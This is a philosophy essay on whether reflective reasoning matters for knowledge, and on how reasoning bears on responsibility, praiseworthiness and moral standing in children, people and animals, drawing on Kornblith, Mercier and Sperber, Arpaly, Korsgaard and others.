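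Sosa has a good answer in the case of an archer who must choose her shots as well as aim them. An archer who knows her range will let distant targets go, and so will waste fewer arrows than an equally skilled archer who doesn't know hers. Similarly, someone who knows that she sees poorly at dusk can avoid forming beliefs about faraway faces then. But an archer who misjudges her range gains nothing by thinking about it. So on this answer, the value of reflection depends on how well people know their own limits, and that is the sort of question Kornblith wants psychologists to investigate.

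Boghossian's defence of reflection depends less on how often reflection succeeds. He favours the view that a person has most reason to believe something only if she could discover by reflection alone that she does. In ideal reasoning, therefore, she could see everything that bears on whether she is reasoning well. Because this is an ideal, experiments in which people fall short of it can't refute it. But Burge would not accept the ideal, because he thinks people can be entitled to beliefs on grounds they could never find out about.

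Boghossian also argues that people can change the rules they reason by, and that this requires reflection. He imagines a man who has always relied on modus ponens and then thinks of apparent counterexamples, in which one conditional contains another. The man resolves not to use the rule without restriction again, and if he is careful he may succeed. Kornblith thinks the piping plover can revise its reasoning too, but Boghossian denies this.

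Ghasemi and colleagues' results from teaching students logic give each philosopher some support. The students learned why a form of argument was a fallacy and then largely stopped accepting it when judging validity, which is the kind of control that Boghossian describes. But when they judged whether the same conclusions were believable, the fallacy influenced them about as much as before.

### Reasons for other people

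Kornblith and Boghossian both discuss reflection mainly as something a person does alone. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the ability to give reasons evolved to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge the reasons they give, rather than for solitary reflection.

On this view, people should be biased when they look for reasons, because they need arguments for their own side to convince others. They can also be lazy, since it takes less effort to offer a weak argument and improve it if somebody objects than to anticipate every objection. But they should be more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, so as not to be misled. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason poorly alone and much better in discussion with those who disagree.

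In *Collaborative Reasoning*, David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) tested students on Wason's four-card problem, alone and in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone chose the right cards, but 75% of the groups did. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the problem, only about 43% of groups of six would include someone who could solve it alone. Some groups must therefore have worked out together an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

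Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) found more direct evidence in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, using a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they were not just being contrary.

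This result makes Kornblith's case against reflection look less general. The participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but they did not use this ability properly when defending their own answers. Likewise, the woman with 100 beliefs may approve almost all the beliefs she thinks are hers but be much more discriminating about those she thinks are someone else's.

Discussion doesn't always help. Many moral and political questions, unlike Wason's problem, have no answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Mercier and Sperber also recognise that when group members agree from the start, they tend to give each other more arguments for what they already think and become more extreme, since nobody has much reason to look for flaws.

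## What follows for responsibility and moral standing?

Suppose a toddler glances into the red box, doesn't notice the toy under tissue paper, and decides it isn't there. A juror glances at a defendant's tattoos and decides he is guilty. Most people would criticise the juror for jumping to a conclusion, but only tell the toddler to look again. Reflectivists often explain this difference by saying that only reflective beings are responsible for what they believe. Burge, in a passage Kornblith quotes, says that a being without the first-person concept "would not be fully responsible intellectually".

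Three questions about the toddler are easy to confuse: whether she is open to criticism for her belief, whether she can deserve praise or blame for what she does, and whether she matters morally for her own sake. They are separate questions, and answering the first two doesn't settle the third. A newborn baby deserves no praise or blame for anything, but hurting her is wrong for her own sake, not only because it would upset her parents.

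### Can a toddler be unreasonable?

In *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, Forcehimes (2025) argues that something can be reasonable or unreasonable only if it results from critical reasoning in Burge's sense. He calls everything else "areasonable". The toddler's hasty belief is areasonable, and so is everything simpler animals believe and do.

Forcehimes reaches this view by ruling out others. He argues that only the actual causes of a belief matter. A driver might reason that a seat belt would help in a crash and put hers on, in a car with a device that would have made her believe this if she had been about to conclude anything else. The device never has to act, so it makes no difference to whether her belief is reasonable. Forcehimes also thinks that a belief is either open to this kind of assessment or not, so the boundary can't fall at some arbitrary point on a scale, such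 as how widely a person would respond to reasons.

To show that reasoning is what matters, Forcehimes compares two ways of coming to believe that you ought to lock out your roommate. It makes sense to call you reasonable or unreasonable if a truthful oracle bombards you with evidence and you draw the conclusion yourself, but not if a neurologist's implant puts the belief directly into your head. But reasoning ranges from processing in the brain to explicit argument, so Forcehimes needs a natural break in that range. He finds it in Burge's distinction, since a reasoner either has thoughts about what supports what or does not.

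The reasoning must also cause the belief in the right way. A man might think so hard about where he left his keys that he gets dizzy, falls over and sees them under the sofa. His reasoning caused his belief, but not by performing its function. Forcehimes, like Mercier and Sperber, takes that function to be helping people justify themselves.

His verdict on the toddler is plausible. Her belief is still open to criticism, since it is false and a glance was poor evidence for it. Forcehimes also allows that a belief can have a warrant like Burge's entitlement without being reasonable, so presumably it can lack one without being unreasonable. This fits how parents tell a child to look again without accusing her of anything.

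The juror is a harder case for Forcehimes. If the tattoos produced her verdict without any critical reasoning, her belief is areasonable too. Forcehimes accepts this, and says the same about an adult's wishful thinking. But a failure to think is much of what people mean when they call a hasty belief unreasonable. Forcehimes can say that the juror's belief becomes open to assessment once she starts to reason about it. He says this about perception, using the comparison of a shopping mall that anyone may enter and where a security guard later removes the undesirables. However, a juror who never reconsidered her verdict would then avoid being called unreasonable by continuing not to think. It seems better to say that she is unreasonable because she could have examined her evidence and didn't. Forcehimes can't say this, because he rules out appealing to what someone would have done in other circumstances.

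The natural break may not be very sharp either. In Melis and Blakey's story about Sam, a child starts to judge sources of evidence before she fully understands what evidence is. If there is no definite answer to whether her distrust of Sam involves a thought about support, there is also none to whether that distrust is open to assessment.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Responsibility for actions can more easily come in degrees. Forcehimes himself thinks it natural to say that people gain control over what they do gradually as they grow up. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of the control that responsibility requires in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in the chapter "Moral Responsibility for Actions" and those around it. On their view, a person has this control if the process that leads to her action, such as deliberating,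 is her own and responds to reasons. They call this process a mechanism.

In this account, someone is receptive to reasons if she recognises them, and reactive if she chooses and acts accordingly. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why Fischer and Ravizza don't make responsibility depend on doing both every time there is a sufficient reason. A weak-willed shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal and is able to resist, but steals anyway, is surely to blame.

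Requiring only that a person would recognise a reason and refrain in at least one possible situation is also too weak. A shoplifter who would see a reason to stop only if a teenager in the café next door were reading a particular novel meets this requirement, but his grasp of reasons is so flawed that he doesn't seem responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a pattern that someone else can understand. She must see, for example, that if one reason would be enough to stop her, a stronger one would be too. But she needs to react to a reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation, because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

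Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing someone about real and hypothetical cases to find out whether her pattern of recognizing reasons makes sense. A toddler would do badly in this interview, and a dog couldn't take part. Other people may pass too easily. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes evidence that autistic people reason well about imaginary situations that someone spells out for them, but often find it harder to think of unstated possibilities. It argues that some of them might therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for everything they do. Young children show a similar gap when they can tell a teacher that pushing hurts but don't think of it in the playground.

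### Huckleberry Finn

The interview can also be too strict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is a kind of theft from Jim's owner and that he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. If an interviewer asked Huck whether the reasons for helping Jim or for turning him in were stronger, he would give the wrong answer.

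Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck still deserves praise. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person and a friend, and these facts move Huck to help. He acts for good reasons, although he can't endorse them. Kantians think a right action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right, so they give Kant's shopkeeper no credit for his fair prices. Arpaly gives him no credit either, but her reason is that he acts for profit, which isn't what makes fair prices right. She also describes a student who preaches the selfishness of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* but loses sleep helping his classmates.

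In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) reports the philosopher Zoë Johnson King's objection that Huck does the right thing only by accident, because he has no idea that he is doing something of the right kind. But it isn't an accident in the way the shopkeeper's fairness is, since the shopkeeper would cheat if that were better for business, whereas Huck sticks by Jim even when he expects to go to hell for it.

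If Arpaly is right, a person can deserve praise for an action that is neither reasonable nor unreasonable on Forcehimes's account. To the extent that Huck reasoned critically about handing Jim over, he concluded that he should do it, and something other than that reasoning made him refuse.

### Praise for a cat

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, argue that anyone who accepts this about Huck must also accept that some animals are praiseworthy. They tell the story of Scarlett, a cat who carried her five kittens out of a burning building. By the end, burns had closed her eyes, and she checked on the kittens blind before she collapsed. The argument runs:

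(1) Someone is praiseworthy for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right.

(2) Rescuing the kittens was right because they would otherwise have suffered or died, and this is why Scarlett rescued them.

So Scarlett is praiseworthy.

Arpaly doesn't accept this. She says a dog can't understand or even keep track of such things as friendship or respect for persons, and that calling it vicious would be like calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler. Borchert and Dewey reply that many animals respond to the pain of others, which is a moral reason if anything is. They add that the more understanding Arpaly requires, the fewer people like Huck she can praise. This second reply is weaker, because Huck understands what a friend is and lacks only the judgement that friendship justifies what he is doing. Arpaly could therefore require quite a lot of understanding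 without excluding him.

The doubtful premise is (2). Mother cats often carry their kittens, and Scarlett may have had an overwhelming urge to retrieve hers without responding to the danger they were in. Borchert and Dewey call explanations by instinct empty, and point out that psychologists who used the word meant rigid, inherited movements, while Scarlett's situation was new to her. But an animal can have an urge with a fixed goal and still pursue that goal in new ways. It would help to know whether she would have left the kittens if the fire had not threatened them.

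Borchert and Dewey also mention experiments in which rats and monkeys refused food when taking it would harm a companion. These are better evidence than a story about a fire, because the animals gave something up and the one that benefited was not their offspring. But they may only have been avoiding a sight or sound they found unpleasant.

Borchert and Dewey don't expect evidence alone to show which explanation is right, since many will always fit what an animal does. They recommend choosing the one that makes the animal's behaviour most rational, given the limits on what it can think, as many psychologists do when explaining human behaviour. If we instead follow Fitzpatrick's principle and choose between explanations only on the evidence, we don't yet know whether Scarlett deserves praise. But Borchert and Dewey can still say that if an animal ever helps another because the other is in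 pain, someone who praises Huck has no good reason not to praise the animal.

Borchert and Dewey compare Scarlett with a woman called Angel, who suffered terrible burns while rescuing her children from a fire. Angel could have thought about her duties as a parent, but she went straight back into the house, and stopping to think would have made her no more admirable. This counts against a critic who might say that people differ from Scarlett because they could act from a sense of duty even when they don't. Hofmann objected in a similar way to McDowell's appeal to unused capacities. Forcehimes's seat belt example also supports Borchert and Dewey, because it suggests that we should assess an action by what actually produced it.

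Many people will find it absurd to praise a cat. Borchert and Dewey answer that whether you are praiseworthy is a separate question from whether anyone ought to praise you. People can argue about whether Napoleon was admirable without owing him anything. Borchert and Dewey use Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects well or badly on her, and she is accountable for it if others may demand that she answer for it. Scarlett's rescue might reflect well on her even though there would be no point in giving her a medal.

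Applying this to blame is less comfortable. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill his rival's cubs. Borchert and Dewey say that it is often unclear whether wild animals do anything wrong, because wolves that stopped killing deer would starve. That defends the wolf better than the lion, since hunger isn't why he kills the cubs. Borchert and Dewey accept that a negative attitude to him may be fitting, although nobody is in a position to blame him.

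### Moral reasons without responsibility

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands proposes a category between moral agents and creatures with no morality. He calls its members "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for what they do. His example is a dog in Chile that ran through heavy traffic to drag an injured dog off a highway. On Rowlands's account, the dog's reason took the form of an emotion. Distress at another's suffering is appropriate only if the suffering really is bad, so the emotion is sensitive to a moral fact, even though the dog can't think "this is bad". A moral agent also understands what she is doing, its consequences, and how to evaluate them. Rowlands thinks this understanding comes in degrees and that animals have too little of it to be responsible.

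Rowlands supports the distinction with the case of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a small child in England in 1993. Even if they were too young to be responsible, he says, their motives were evil. Delon finds this less clear, partly because a court convicted them. He adds that adults judge children's motives partly to turn them into responsible people, and nobody is trying to do this with a dog.

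Delon thinks Rowlands faces a dilemma. If a being can deserve praise just because it is moved by what makes an action right, as Arpaly's account of Huck suggests, then moral subjects are responsible after all. But if they understand too little to be responsible, it is doubtful that they act for moral reasons in any full sense. Delon came to think that Watson's distinction might offer a way out. The dog's courage could be attributable to it, although the dog need not answer to us for anything it does.

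Some philosophers think animals might still be answerable to each other. Dogs bow to invite others to play, and dogs that play unfairly after bowing are less likely to find partners. Whether this counts as holding a dog responsible depends on whether the others resent the cheating or have just learned that the dog bites.

Carty plausibly argues that children gradually become partially responsible agents. Carty adds that human emotions are fine-grained enough to reflect how responsible a child is. A father may be mildly annoyed with a four-year-old who snatches a toy but properly angry with a ten-year-old who does the same.

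Delon also reports a reason to be careful about calling animals moral or immoral. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, whatever they think of the animals' intelligence or ability to feel. This finding is about people's attitudes and gives no reason to think that a being must behave well to have moral standing. Borchert and Dewey point out that a dog that rescued its owner could deserve praise even if it had no moral standing.

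### Standing and rational agency

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a vase may wrong its owner but can't wrong the vase. Kant held that only rational beings, who can govern themselves by principles, are ends in themselves. He thought people should treat animals kindly, but mainly because those who are cruel to animals become cruel to other people.

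Hsiao (2015) argues that animals have no moral status because they lack a "root capacity for rational agency", and that being able to feel isn't morally important in itself.

If rational agency means being able to evaluate one's reasons, newborn babies and toddlers don't have it, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Yet almost everyone thinks they matter for their own sake, and as much as anybody else. Either moral standing doesn't depend on rational agency, or these people have rational agency in some less obvious sense.

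The word "root" points to the second answer, that every human being has the capacity by nature, even if she is too young to have developed it or a disability prevents her from using it. This is plausible for a healthy baby. But when a person's brain could never have supported reflection, saying that she has the capacity seems to mean only that most human beings do, and it is unclear why her standing should depend on what other people can do. If a dog were born with the ability to assess arguments, we wouldn't ignore that ability because other dogs lack it. A defender could say that having either the abilities oneself or membership in a species that typically has them is enough for standing, but this doesn't explain why the species should matter.

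Other philosophers say that babies and disabled people have moral standing because of their relationships, as somebody's children and as members of human communities. Relationships create special duties, but an abandoned baby whom nobody knows about matters as much as one with a large family.

Someone who accepts the continuity view could keep the link between moral standing and rational agency but require less for rational agency. If responding to reasons is enough, the toddler has moral standing, and so do chimpanzees and probably rats. Newborns and the most severely disabled people might still lack it.

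### Korsgaard on fellow creatures

Korsgaard denies that other animals can step back from their inclinations, and she also denies that they can be praiseworthy, though Borchert and Dewey credit her with taking the possibility seriously. But in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues, against Kant, that animals are ends in themselves. In outline, the argument is this:

(1) When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as good absolutely, meaning that everyone has reason to care about it.

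(2) Their only ground for doing so is that it is good for them, so they are treating themselves as ends in themselves.

(3) Much of what they claim in this way, such as food or freedom from pain, is good for them because they are animals, not because they can reflect.

So they are committed to treating any creature for whom things can be good or bad as an end in itself.

Korsgaard thinks Kant missed this because he didn't distinguish between two ways of being an end in itself. Only a being that can reflect on its reasons can take part in making moral laws and be bound by them. But the laws these beings make can protect others, just as a country's laws protect children too young to vote. She doesn't base her case on a comparison with babies or disabled people, and she objects to treating infants as a kind of creature, because infancy is a stage in a human life.

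The first premise is the easiest to doubt. A hungry woman can eat her lunch without supposing that everyone else has a reason to care whether she gets it. Korsgaard could answer that the woman does suppose this as soon as someone takes her lunch and she complains that he had no right to. A critic might instead accept (1) but say that the woman's lunch matters because she is a reflective being who has chosen to eat it. This argument is less convincing about pain. Someone with a toothache wants it to stop because it hurts, and she would still have that reason if she lost the ability to reflect.

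### Standing and sentience

Other philosophers base moral standing on sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer popularized the view in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration no matter whose they are.

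On these views, a being has moral standing if it can feel, whether it can evaluate reasons or only respond to them. A newborn baby, an adult with a severe cognitive disability and a cat all have moral standing, while a being that could assess every argument perfectly but felt nothing would not. Korsgaard's view protects most of the same creatures, but she thinks suffering is bad because it is bad for the one who suffers. She therefore rejects the view of utilitarians like Singer that we can add up what is good and bad for different creatures and aim for the best total.

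Hsiao would object that sentience cannot give anyone moral standing. But if a toddler burns her hand on a pan, the burn is bad for her whether or not she can evaluate reasons, now or later.

Reflection affects what can harm a creature. Only someone who understands promises can feel betrayed by a broken one, and a patient who knows what an operation involves may dread it for weeks. But she can also tell herself that the pain afterwards will end in a few days. A dog having the same operation is spared the dread but can't know that the pain will end.
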